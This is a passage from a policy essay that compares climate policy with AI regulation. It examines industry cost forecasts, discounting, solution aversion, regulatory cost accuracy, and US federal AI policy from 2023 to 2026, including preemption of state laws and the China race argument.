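The result holds only if the developer can predict that its customer will comply, and the customer can replace the missing safety work. A company that builds a clinical notes application may be unable to fix a flaw deep inside someone else's model. It might then leave the market, or sell an unsafe product and risk the penalty. The gains in the last row also require customers who can recognise safety and will pay for it, which is least likely when most of the harm falls on other people.

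Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the model is "not a measure of any existing law" and does not show whether governments should use audits, taxes or liability. To test it, researchers would need to know what developers spend on safety before and after a law that applies only to their customers. Developers rarely publish those figures, and requiring them to do so would itself be early regulation.

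## Climate policy: how cost forecasts shaped belief and delay

People who argue that governments stop worrying about a danger once the remedy looks expensive usually cite climate policy. Climate policy also provides a way to test the cost objection, because economists began forecasting the cost of cutting emissions more than thirty years ago, and the dates for some of those forecasts have now passed.

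### The Senate and the Kyoto Protocol

At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, most of the world's governments signed a convention with voluntary goals for limiting greenhouse gases. Most of them, including the United States, missed the goals. In Berlin in 1995, the governments agreed to negotiate binding limits for developed countries only. The deadline was a meeting in Kyoto in December 1997.

Five months before that meeting, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican. According to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*, the resolution opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that bound developed countries without also giving developing countries scheduled commitments in the same period. The resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate.

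The senators voted unanimously but disagreed about the danger, as the debate in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) shows. Hagel argued that scientists had not established that warming was a problem, and that it was common sense to be certain of a problem before adopting a solution. This is the opposite of Principle 15, which the United States had accepted at Rio. Byrd thought that human activity was probably warming the planet and that the evidence justified "taking some action and taking it now". He wanted binding commitments from every large emitter, with easier terms for poorer countries. Both men voted for the same text, so the vote is weak evidence of what senators believed.

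Byrd's objection about developing countries has held up well. Hagel predicted that China would pass the United States as the largest emitter by 2015, and it did around 2006. A treaty with no limits on China's emissions would have left out most of the growth in emissions that followed.

Hagel cited an estimate by the consulting firm Charles River Associates that holding emissions at 1990 levels would reduce economic growth by one percentage point a year at first and by three later. He did not mention that the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, had paid for the work. The Clinton administration had no estimate of its own to counter it. By Hagel's account, Janet Yellen, who then chaired the President's Council of Economic Advisers, had just told a House committee that the official modelling effort had failed. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions,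 also warned of economic harm, forecasting the loss of 1.25 to 1.5 million jobs.

### How the forecasters arrived at high costs

The historian Benjamin Franta's *Weaponizing economics* (2021) is the fullest history of these forecasts. It follows the consultants at Charles River Associates from their first report for the Petroleum Institute in 1991 to the Trump administration's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. In the 1991 report, the economist David Montgomery concluded that cutting emissions by a fifth would require a tax of $200 a ton and leave national output 1.7% lower by 2020. He also claimed, on little evidence, that avoiding warming would bring no economic benefit before 2100.

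For the 1997 forecast, Montgomery and his colleagues Paul Bernstein and Thomas Rutherford began with a future without climate policy, in which emissions from developed countries grew by about 60% by 2030. They compared it with two targets, a return to 1990 levels by 2010 and a deeper cut, to find how much countries would have to eliminate each year. They assumed that countries would do this mainly by using less energy, and calculated how far prices would have to rise to cause that reduction, based on how easily the economy of the time could substitute labour and capital for energy. The model allowed for carbon-free energy once prices rose high enough, but its cost was fixed at six times that of fossil fuel, or four times in the optimistic case. The resulting carbon price was $200 to $350 a ton in 2010 and $430 to $580 in 2030.

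Two of these choices matter most. The model assumed that the unregulated economy already worked as well as it could, so any limit on emissions had to produce a loss. It also counted no benefit from preventing warming or air pollution. Bernstein later told Franta that the reports should have been used to compare policies with the same climate result, and that he regretted that people used them as a reason to do nothing.

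After governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, Montgomery and Bernstein estimated that it would cost the United States $100 billion a year, ten times the administration's estimate. Much of the gap arose because the administration assumed that American firms could meet most of their obligations by buying cheap emission permits abroad, while its critics doubted that such a market would exist. In 1998 the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, published estimates ranging from $67 to $348 per ton of carbon, depending on how much of the cut the country had to make at home. Forecasters without an oil-industry client could therefore also reach high figures. Bernstein told Franta that the firm's work resembled that of other modelling groups, though several of those also had fossil-fuel funding.

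Politicians kept using the figures for longer than the underlying assumptions justified. Senator James Inhofe cited the firm against a bipartisan bill for a national carbon market, which the Senate rejected by 55 votes to 43, and opponents quoted the firm again in the debates of 2005, 2008 and 2009. One member of the House called it "independent" while saying that the 2009 bill would lead to the loss of more than two million jobs. In 2013 Inhofe told the Senate that, to his knowledge, nobody had ever challenged the firm's credibility.

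Franta concludes that the consultants played a key role in defeating these measures. He shows convincingly that opponents used the forecasts, but how many votes the forecasts changed is less clear. Senators from coal states had other reasons to vote no, and politicians on every side cite numbers to support decisions they have already made. Franta also discloses that he has worked as a consulting expert for climate litigation, to which his findings may be relevant. President Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001, citing its cost.

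### Stern, Nordhaus and the discount rate

Economists who accepted the science still disagreed about how fast to act. In a 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern estimated that unchecked warming would do damage equivalent to losing at least 5% of world output every year, and possibly 20%, while avoiding the worst of it would cost about 1%. He called for deep emissions cuts at once. William Nordhaus of Yale University wanted a modest carbon tax that rose over time. In a 2007 review of Stern's report, he traced most of their disagreement to the discount rate, the rate at which a gain or loss counts for less with each year it lies in the future.

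Both men used the same standard formula:

r = ρ + ηg.

Here r is the discount rate, and ρ is pure time preference, or how much less well-being counts just because it comes later. g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η is the curvature of utility, as in Charles Jones's model of AI. If our descendants are much richer than we are, a dollar of damage will hurt them less, so a higher η or g raises the discount rate.

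| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (ρ) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Curvature of utility (η) | 1 | 2 |
| Growth in consumption per person (g) | 1.3% | about 2% |
| Discount rate (r) | 1.4% | about 5.5% |
| Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years | $249,000 | $4,700 |

Stern's discount rate justifies spending 53 times as much today as Nordhaus's does to prevent the same damage a century from now. When Nordhaus put Stern's values for time preference and the curvature of the utility function into his own climate model, the best carbon tax for 2015 rose from about $35 to about $360 per ton of carbon, with no change in the climate science.

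Stern defended his choice on ethical grounds. He argued that people should not count for less because they are born later, and he included the 0.1% only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out first. Nordhaus replied that governments should use rates consistent with the returns people demand on their savings, because money spent on climate could instead earn those returns elsewhere and leave future generations richer. He also calculated that more than half of the damages Stern estimated would fall after 2800. Both positions concern how to value the future and are not findings about the climate. Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 economists who had published on discounting and reported in 2018 that the median recommended rate was 2%, closer to Stern's than to Nordhaus's.

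Martin Weitzman of Harvard University thought both men had focused on the wrong thing. He saw the small chance of a catastrophe, which an average forecast of damage largely hides, as the main reason for strong measures. A government that wants to insure against a catastrophe may be right to act quickly even if Nordhaus is right about discounting.

Stronger curvature in the utility function means that extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer. It made the planner in Jones's model stop using AI sooner, but in the climate formula it makes delaying emissions cuts look better, because the people harmed will be richer. The effects differ because climate damage in the formula reduces people's consumption, while AI in Jones's model could kill them.

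Nordhaus took warming seriously and supported a carbon tax, but he opposed rapid emissions cuts because he thought they would cost more than they were worth. So someone can object to the cost of precaution without having persuaded themselves to dismiss the danger.

### Solution aversion in experiments

Critics rely on psychology experiments as evidence that dislike of a remedy can change belief in the problem. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reported four studies. Three tested whether Republicans doubt environmental science partly because the best-known remedies conflict with their values, and the fourth tested for the same tendency among people who favour gun control.

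In the main climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century. Some then read about a regulatory remedy, such as a carbon tax, and others about a free-market remedy, such as innovative green technology. According to *Denying problems when we don't like the political solutions* (2014), a press release from Duke University, 22% of Republicans in the regulation group accepted that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement claimed, compared with 55% in the free-market group. Democrats gave similar answers in both groups.

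The gun-control study, which concerned violent home break-ins, found the same bias among liberals. When the proposed remedy was looser gun laws, participants who favoured strict gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen.

The samples were small. Each experiment had fewer than 200 participants, the smallest had 120, and the climate result concerns only the Republicans among them. Suppose a sample of 120 included 40 Republicans, divided equally between the two remedies. The gap of 33 percentage points would then have a margin of error of about 28 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 5 to 61 points. The researchers said that larger samples and more specific methods would give a clearer picture (Duke Today, 2014).

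The result could also reflect distrust of the source. A participant who sees a temperature forecast next to a proposal for a carbon tax may suspect that the forecast comes from a campaigner and trust it less. That participant would be judging the source, perhaps mistakenly, rather than refusing to face an unwelcome remedy.

In a later and much larger experiment, Lasse Stötzer and Florian Zimmermann tested whether money has the same effect. They surveyed about 4,000 American adults and gave some of them a chance to keep up to $20 that would otherwise go to organisations fighting climate change. Being able to keep the money did not make people more sceptical about climate change, as it should have if people adjust their beliefs to excuse a selfish choice. The University of Bonn (2024) suggests that some people instead treat disbelief as part of their identity, something that sets them apart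 from other political groups.

The two experiments tested different reasons for disliking a remedy. Beliefs changed when Campbell and Kay varied how well the remedy fitted participants' politics, but not when Stötzer and Zimmermann varied how much it cost participants personally. The charge against AI policymakers is mainly about expense, so the second experiment, which was better powered, is evidence against it. However, the $20 at stake in that experiment is trivial compared with a company's revenue or a country's growth.

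Surveys cannot show whether doubt about climate change leads people to oppose climate policy or opposition to the policy leads them to doubt climate change. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) surveyed more than a thousand Americans and found that stronger belief in climate change went with more support for climate policy among Democrats, independents and Republicans. They acknowledged that opposition to the policy might be reducing belief. *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians*, a study of eight countries, found that politicians' views on cutting emissions were closely associated with their views on whether humans cause warming.

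Related findings have not always replicated. Earlier research suggested that environmental appeals would persuade conservatives if they invoked patriotism and other conservative values. The replication database behind FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* records a 2026 attempt by Voit and colleagues to repeat that result. The appeals failed to bring conservatives and liberals closer together. The experiment varied the wording of the appeal but not the remedy, so it does not refute solution aversion, though it suggests caution about assuming that a short text can easily change political beliefs. Campbell and Kay's work makes it plausible that disliking a remedy lowers belief in the problem, but it does not show how much of any real change in policy this explains.

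### Forecast costs and measured costs

If early rules usually cost less than forecast, governments should discount the forecasts that opponents cite. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared cost forecasts with later assessments for 28 rules, most of them American environmental and workplace-safety rules. They counted a forecast as accurate if it was within 25% of the later figure. Forecasters had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3.

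However, forecasts of the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution or protecting one worker, were often accurate for rules from the two main federal agencies in the sample. They were too high about as often as they were too low. The forecasts of total cost were too high largely because the rules did less than expected. If an agency expects 1,000 plants to install a $1 million filter but only 600 do, the total cost is $600 million instead of the forecast $1 billion, even though the agency got the filter's price right. The public also gets 40% less protection than the agency promised.

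Forecasters did consistently overestimate unit costs for rules that worked through economic incentives, such as tradable permits, because firms found cheaper methods that nobody had foreseen. The 28 rules were also ones that somebody had chosen to study afterward, so they may not represent regulation in general. The comparison covers only compliance costs, so it cannot show whether a rule delayed or prevented a valuable product.

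The best-known incentive rule is the American market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain. In 1990 Congress set a declining cap on emissions from power plants and let plant owners trade permits. Analysts at the time estimated that the program would cost roughly $2 billion to $6 billion a year once the cap was fully in force. Curtis Carlson, Dallas Burtraw and colleagues later estimated the annual cost at about $1 billion. Emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, while the output of coal-fired plants rose by a quarter.

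Trading accounts for only part of the saving. Congress had deregulated the railways in 1980, which made it cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming to power plants further east, a development that forecasters had missed. Some plants would have switched to that coal without any law. The law's design still mattered, because a rule that required a particular machine, such as a scrubber on every chimney, would have prevented owners from using the cheaper coal instead.

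A more recent example is the Clean Power Plan, which the Obama administration issued in 2015 to reduce power plants' carbon dioxide emissions to 32% below their 2005 level by 2030. Inhofe told the Senate that such a policy would cost $300 billion to $400 billion a year, a figure taken from forecasts for much broader carbon markets. The Environmental Protection Agency expected less than $10 billion. The Supreme Court blocked the plan before it took effect, yet by 2019 emissions had already fallen by about a third, mainly because cheap natural gas, wind and solar power had displaced coal.

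The power sector reached the target without the rule, so the rule would have cost little and achieved little. Harrington and colleagues found this pattern, in which an error about what would have happened anyway inflates estimates of both cost and benefit. The episode is stronger evidence against the 1997 assumption that clean energy would always cost at least four times as much as fossil fuel. It does not prove the forecast for 2010 wrong, because solar power was still expensive then and the United States had not cut its emissions below the 1990 level.

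### Environmental rules and competitiveness

During the Senate debate, Hagel quoted a draft study for the Department of Energy which concluded that binding limits on six heavy industries would mostly move production, jobs and emissions to countries outside the treaty. Economists call this movement of emissions carbon leakage. If leakage is large, a country pays for a rule that barely reduces global emissions.

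In the 1990s, Michael Porter of Harvard Business School argued instead that well-designed environmental rules push firms to find savings they had overlooked, and can leave them more competitive than rivals in countries with weaker rules. Economists distinguish a weak form of this Porter hypothesis, in which rules stimulate innovation, from a strong form, in which the innovation more than covers the cost of the rule. Critics of the strong form objected that firms seldom need a regulator to make them take profitable opportunities.

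In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the evidence and found that countries that regulated first suffered measurable short-run losses of trade, jobs, plants and productivity, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These losses were small compared with other influences on where firms produce. Regulation led to more clean innovation, but generally too little to repay firms for the cost of compliance. The research therefore supports Porter's weak claim more than his strong one.

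A small national effect can still be severe for the people who bear it. Michael Greenstone estimated in 2002 that American counties under stricter air-pollution rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries over fifteen years, compared with counties not under those rules. Some of those jobs moved to other counties, so the figure overstates the national loss. But Reed Walker found in 2013 that workers in newly regulated plants lost earnings equal to about 20% of their annual pay before the rules, mostly because those who lost their jobs earned less elsewhere. Such losses would hardly affect an average for the whole economy, but senators from the affected states would hear about them.

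For carbon, economic models have typically predicted that if a group of rich countries cuts emissions, between 5% and 20% of the reduction will reappear elsewhere. Studies of the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005, have found little evidence of a shift that large. Jonathan Colmer and colleagues found that regulated French manufacturers reduced their emissions by 14% to 16% compared with similar unregulated firms, with no detectable fall in output and no sign that they had moved the pollution abroad. Another team, including Dechezleprêtre, examined multinational companies and found no evidence that they had shifted emissions to their plants outside Europe.

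These results come from years when carbon was cheap and the EU gave exposed industries most of their permits free. They may not hold at the higher prices of the 2020s. The EU is now phasing out the free permits and replacing them with a border levy, which charges importers of goods such as steel, cement and fertiliser for the carbon emitted in making them. The levy has applied to imports only since January 2026, so it is too early to tell whether it protects European producers or leads other countries to price carbon themselves.

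The levy directly addresses Byrd's complaint about competitors who escape the rules, because it charges them at the border. The EU's AI Act likewise binds foreign sellers. But both measures protect European firms only in their home market. A steelmaker or AI developer that exports still competes abroad with firms under looser rules.

### Comparing AI with climate change

An article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, argues that AI policy can learn from climate policy. It says that AI and climate change both threaten the whole world and could do irreversible damage, and that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies strong measures in each case, as Weitzman argued for climate change. The article calls AI "climate change on steroids" because some experts expect the worst AI risks within several years, while the greatest climate risks are decades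 or centuries away. It also warns that AI proposals could end up like the carbon tax, which economists have recommended for years and Congress has never passed.

Critics of the AI industry such as Stephen Casper and his co-authors liken present-day demands for more proof to the tactics of the tobacco and oil industries. The comparison is awkward in one respect, since oil companies publicly denied a danger that their own researchers had described, while several AI companies have publicized the dangers of their technology. When an AI executive opposes a rule, people can therefore compare that position with the executive's public record of concern, which few oil executives had.

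The most obvious difference between climate change and AI is the degree of scientific agreement. The fair comparison is with climate science in 1997 rather than today, when warming has already happened. By then, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the research for governments, had found only that the balance of evidence suggested a human influence on climate. But even Fred Singer, the sceptic whose article Hagel placed in the record, accepted that the greenhouse effect exists and that greenhouse gases were increasing, though he disputed how much warming would follow. With AI, experts dispute the mechanism as well as the size of the risk. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 5%, but the answers varied widely.

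Stern and Nordhaus disagreed so widely because the damage they were discounting was a century away. For damage ten years away, their discount rates give present values that differ by a factor of only about 1.5. Discounting therefore cannot justify dismissing an AI catastrophe expected within a decade. An opponent of a precautionary rule has to argue that the catastrophe is improbable or that the rule would not prevent it. Faster harm also leaves less time to correct a bad forecast. The sulphur dioxide cap tightened over two decades, which gave regulators and firms time to learn what compliance cost.

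AI regulation needs agreement from fewer parties than climate policy does. Billions of people and nearly every business emit greenhouse gases, and the Berlin negotiators left out more than 130 developing countries because they could not agree on terms for all. Only a few companies in two countries train the most capable AI models, so a regulator could inspect each of them. This makes an AI agreement easier to negotiate, but a single defector is more likely to defeat its purpose. A country that ignores a climate treaty adds its share to a common total, whereas one AI developer that ignores a safety rule might cause the whole disaster. The number of parties also grows as older capabilities spread through freely downloadable models.

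A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever someone emits it, and chimney monitors can count the tons, so governments can tax emissions or let companies trade permits. AI risk has no such unit. Lawmakers have used the computing power used in training as a substitute, but two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in capability and safety. Without a unit, nobody can set up a market like the acid-rain programme, which made sulphur dioxide cheap to control. AI rules are therefore more likely to resemble the inspections and equipment standards for which Harrington and colleagues found no consistent overestimate of unit costs. This makes the acid-rain programme a poor basis for expecting AI rules to cost less than forecast.

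AI regulation puts a different kind of benefit at stake than climate policy does. A household that switches from coal power to wind power still has electricity, so the cost of the policy is the difference in price between two ways of making the same thing. A delayed AI model may have no substitute. If it would have found a new medicine, patients go without until somebody releases a comparable one. This makes the claim about delayed benefits stronger for AI than it was for Kyoto. The claim is also more speculative, because economists in 1997 knew what energy was worth, while the value of an unreleased model is harder to estimate. The strength of the objection also depends on the rule. A duty to publish test results might delay a model by days, while a licensing system could delay it by years.

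### Three tests for the charge

The climate record suggests the following tests for whether the cost of a policy has made people stop worrying about the harm it is meant to prevent. Each test has an example in climate politics, and each can mislead if used alone.

The charge of self-deception requires that the people who object to a policy's cost also start playing down the danger itself. Byrd supported restrictive conditions for a climate treaty while saying openly that warming was real, and Nordhaus opposed fast emissions cuts while saying the same. A government that drops an AI rule because of its price but still describes AI as dangerous is making a trade-off, wise or foolish, rather than deceiving itself.

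George W. Bush promised in his 2000 presidential campaign to limit carbon dioxide from power plants. In March 2001 he withdrew the promise in a letter to Hagel and three other senators. He cited an official forecast of higher electricity prices and, in the same passage, the incomplete state of scientific knowledge about climate change, even though the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had strengthened its finding two months earlier that humans were causing most of the recent warming. This sequence of pledge, cost forecast and renewed doubt is what solution aversion would predict. Yet that June, after the National Academy of Sciences had confirmed the panel's main conclusion, Bush publicly acknowledged the Academy's finding and kept his policy, so his objection to the cost outlasted his doubts about the science.

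Visible damage should revive a worry that people had suppressed, but it should take more than one incident to change the minds of people who had never worried or had learned that the danger was small. Belief can also recover for other reasons, however. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Republicans who saw solid evidence of warming fell from 49% in April 2008 to 35% in October 2009, as a carbon-market bill moved through Congress, then returned to 48% by October 2012. The bill had died in 2010, so the recovery fits solution aversion, but the economy also fell into a deep recession and began to recover over the same years. Between 2008 and 2009, belief fell even further among independents, from 75% to 53%, although they had less partisan reason to dislike the bill. Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal attributed the general decline mainly to economic insecurity.

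Renewed concern therefore matters most when it comes soon after an incident, while the unwelcome rule is still under discussion. If concern returns only after the rule is gone, the people expressing it no longer risk bearing the rule's costs.

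## The United States government, 2023 to mid-2026

The federal government went from proposing early rules for AI to opposing them in about two years. In 2023 the president, senators from both parties and the head of OpenAI all wanted some form of early regulation. By the end of 2025 a new president had ordered government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. The people involved gave reasons at each step, so it is possible to check whether they had stopped believing AI was dangerous or had only come to oppose early regulation.

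### Licensing and reporting in 2023

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee, "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" (Quartz, *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI*). In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he called regulation "essential" and asked the government to consider licensing or registration for models above a certain level of capability. Developers of those models would have to test them before release and publish the results. Altman wrote that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had already released vastly outweighed their risks, so his concern was with more capable future models.

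The law firm Pillsbury lists three Democrats (Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker) and one Republican (Lindsey Graham) among the senators who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing, but Congress never created one.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued that October, was much milder than Altman's proposal because companies didn't need permission to train or release models. The order used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and hand over the results of their safety tests.

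The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but never finished them. It expected no more than 15 companies to reach the thresholds and estimated that their paperwork would take about 5,000 hours a year in total. At $500 an hour, that comes to $2.5 million a year. The estimate leaves out the cost of the tests themselves, though the leading developers already ran many of those voluntarily.

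### The reversal of 2025

The Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's order in its July 2024 platform, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), he called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". This is an objection to how Biden regulated AI, and it leaves open whether advanced models are dangerous.

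The claim that Biden's order paralysed the industry also conflicts with the investment figures. In 2024, the only full year in which the order was in force, American companies attracted about $109 billion of private AI investment, roughly twelve times as much as Chinese companies. Investors might have spent even more without the order.

Vice President Vance gave the new administration's fullest explanation of its AI policy in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in a series of government meetings that Britain had started. Kraus (2025) reports in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" and said restricting AI would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies" of recent generations. He suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. He took one danger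 seriously, warning that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and were using it for surveillance, propaganda and military purposes. But he treated accidents and loss of control as a distraction, and nothing else in the federal record came as close to dismissing the risk itself.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's closing declaration, which did little more than acknowledge a need for cooperation on AI governance. More than 60 countries signed it, including China, India and Japan, according to ECFR's *Regulate or stagnate* (2025).

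Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) contrasts his support for licensing in 2023 with his new view that requiring the government's prior approval for models would be "disastrous". The official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), shows a smaller change than "disastrous" suggests. Altman was answering Senator Ted Cruz, who had asked how harmful a "heavy handed prior approval" process would be. When Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no and added that "some policy is good". He said he had become more afraid of rules going too far "as I have learned more about how the world works".

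Schatz also said that nobody on his side of the committee was proposing European-style prior approval. Altman had been the best-known American advocate of licensing.

To support his case, Cruz said that European companies receive 6% of the world's funding for AI start-ups, a tenth of what American companies get, and that the American economy, which was about the same size as Europe's in 1993, is now more than 50% larger. Neither figure measures the cost of AI rules. The EU's AI Act became law only in August 2024, long after the funding gap had opened. Cruz attributed nearly all of the difference in growth to technology and shale drilling, and AI rules don't affect shale drilling. The size comparison also depends on the strength of the dollar, and most of the gap disappears once economists adjust for lower prices in Europe. Older European laws on data and online services may have held back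 technology companies, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

### The fight over state laws

With Biden's order gone, the states became the main source of binding AI rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large tax and spending bill. Supporters said that differing state requirements would burden companies and that the country would lose the AI race to China without the moratorium. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted at least 200 state laws that the moratorium would have blocked, from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

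A late compromise would have shortened the moratorium to five years, but it failed, and on July 1 senators voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Hung (2026) calls this a clear rejection but argues that the pressure to centralise authority in Washington persists. Like the unanimous vote before Kyoto, this one is weak evidence of what senators thought about the danger. Cruz, the moratorium's chief supporter, voted to remove it once the compromise had failed. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who had negotiated the compromise with him, abandoned it because she feared it would weaken state protections for children and musicians. Those protections addressed harms that were already happening, which made them easier to defend against a cost argument than protections against a hypothetical catastrophe.

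Three weeks later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which argued that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The plan also told the government to test leading models for dangers to national security, including help with biological weapons. The administration had already renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation, but had kept its testing work.

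In December 2025, after the Senate had refused to block state AI laws, Trump tried to restrict them by executive order. Executive Order 14365 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. Only Congress or the courts can displace a state law, so on March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework for legislation.

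The framework called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It proposed protections for children but opposed creating a new federal regulator for AI. Both the framework and the order before it treated the number and burden of the rules as the problem, but neither claimed that AI was harmless.

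### The $600 billion estimate

In November 2025, Congress was considering whether to add preemption, a federal law that displaces state laws, to the annual defence bill. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimated in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. CCIA is a trade group that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

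Federal agencies would save $39 billion of that total on contractors. Wagener assumed that agencies will spend $1.3 trillion on consultants, accountants and other professional services over ten years. He took from CCIA's own research a 15% productivity gain for workers who use AI, and assumed that uniform rules would raise AI use by 20%. He multiplied the two to get a 3% saving. He gives no source for the 20%, and the multiplication works only if an extra 20 workers in every 100 start using AI. If 50 in 100 would have used it anyway, a 20% increase adds only 10 more, and the saving falls by half.

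The other $561 billion, or 94% of the total, is extra tax revenue. Wagener began with a projection by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that generative AI will make the American economy 1.5% larger by 2035. He spread this gain evenly over the decade, which adds $659 billion to output in the final year, and assumed that the government would collect 17.3% of the extra output each year. He credited the whole gain to preemption. His table compares the economy with preemption to the official baseline forecast, so it implies that AI would otherwise add nothing to growth for ten years.

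The Penn Wharton projection does not depend on preemption. The researchers published it in September 2025, after states had passed more than 100 AI laws that year. They based it on the tasks that AI can perform and on how quickly people adopted earlier technologies such as the commercial web. They warned that a budget estimate was premature but, as Knowledge at Wharton reports, thought generative AI might reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same decade. CCIA therefore expects 40% more money from one legal change than the researchers expect from the entire technology. Timing probably explains part of the gap, because Penn Wharton's model puts the fastest growth in the early 2030s, and spreading the gain evenly moves much of it into earlier years.

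The $561 billion figure is right only if state laws prevent AI from raising productivity anywhere in the country until 2036. Wagener makes a weaker claim, that adoption "would likely slow significantly". His growth path can be used to estimate what a slowdown would cost.

| Effect of state laws without preemption | Tax revenue that preemption would add, 2026–2035 |
|---|---|
| They block the entire gain from AI (CCIA's assumption) | $561 billion |
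| They delay the gain by one year | $97 billion |
| They block a tenth of the gain | $56 billion |
| They do not affect adoption | $0 |

Nobody has measured which row is closest to the truth. CCIA counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but the count is a poor measure of the burden. For example, a law against deepfakes of political candidates is unlikely to stop an accounting firm from using AI. CCIA also asserts, again without evidence, that each future state law will conflict with another state's. A few demanding laws in large states could matter much more than a hundred narrow ones, so an estimate based on particular laws would be more informative than one based on the number of laws.

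An earlier version shows how much the total depends on method. In May 2025, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put the benefit at up to $269 billion, of which $204 billion was tax revenue. The tax figure nearly tripled in six months, mainly because the new version compounded annual growth. That method is sounder, but CCIA had no new evidence about how state laws affect adoption.

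CCIA expects $47 billion of extra revenue in 2030, which is a reasonable forecast of what AI might bring the Treasury. In a Yale team's model, revenue that year changes little if AI raises growth slowly, but rises by $216 billion if the economy grows by 3.3% a year, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). The weakness of CCIA's estimate is that it assumes preemption would cause the increase.

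The estimates also had less influence than the oil industry's climate forecasts. The Senate struck the moratorium five weeks after CCIA published the first estimate, and Congress left preemption out of the defence bill after the second.

### The argument that rules would let China win

China appears in almost every official argument against AI rules. Cruz told the May 2025 hearing that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and OpenAI warned the White House that March of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He argues that it depends on three false assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that rules seriously slow innovation, and that racing ahead makes a country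 safer.

Abiri disputes the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. These figures come from Stanford University's AI Index, which drew them from a website where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The Index's 2026 edition put the gap at 2.7% in March 2026. But people may like two chatbots about equally even when one is much better at difficult work, so votes can hide a difference in capability.

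Estimates in months are more useful for judging how much a delay would matter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind. By these estimates the American lead has stayed fairly steady, whereas Abiri suggests it has collapsed.

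A lead of a few months can be used to argue for either side. Abiri thinks it cannot justify giving up lasting safeguards. An opponent can reply that a single slow licensing decision could erase so short a lead. Which argument is stronger depends on how much those months matter. They would matter most if AI began to speed up its own development, because the leader could then use its head start to pull further ahead.

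Abiri's evidence that rules do little to slow innovation is weaker. He relies partly on what companies say about well-designed rules and partly on research into environmental regulation. A review he cites, by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, supports him only in part, since innovation seldom made up for what the rules cost. Abiri credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD, but both also received substantial government support.

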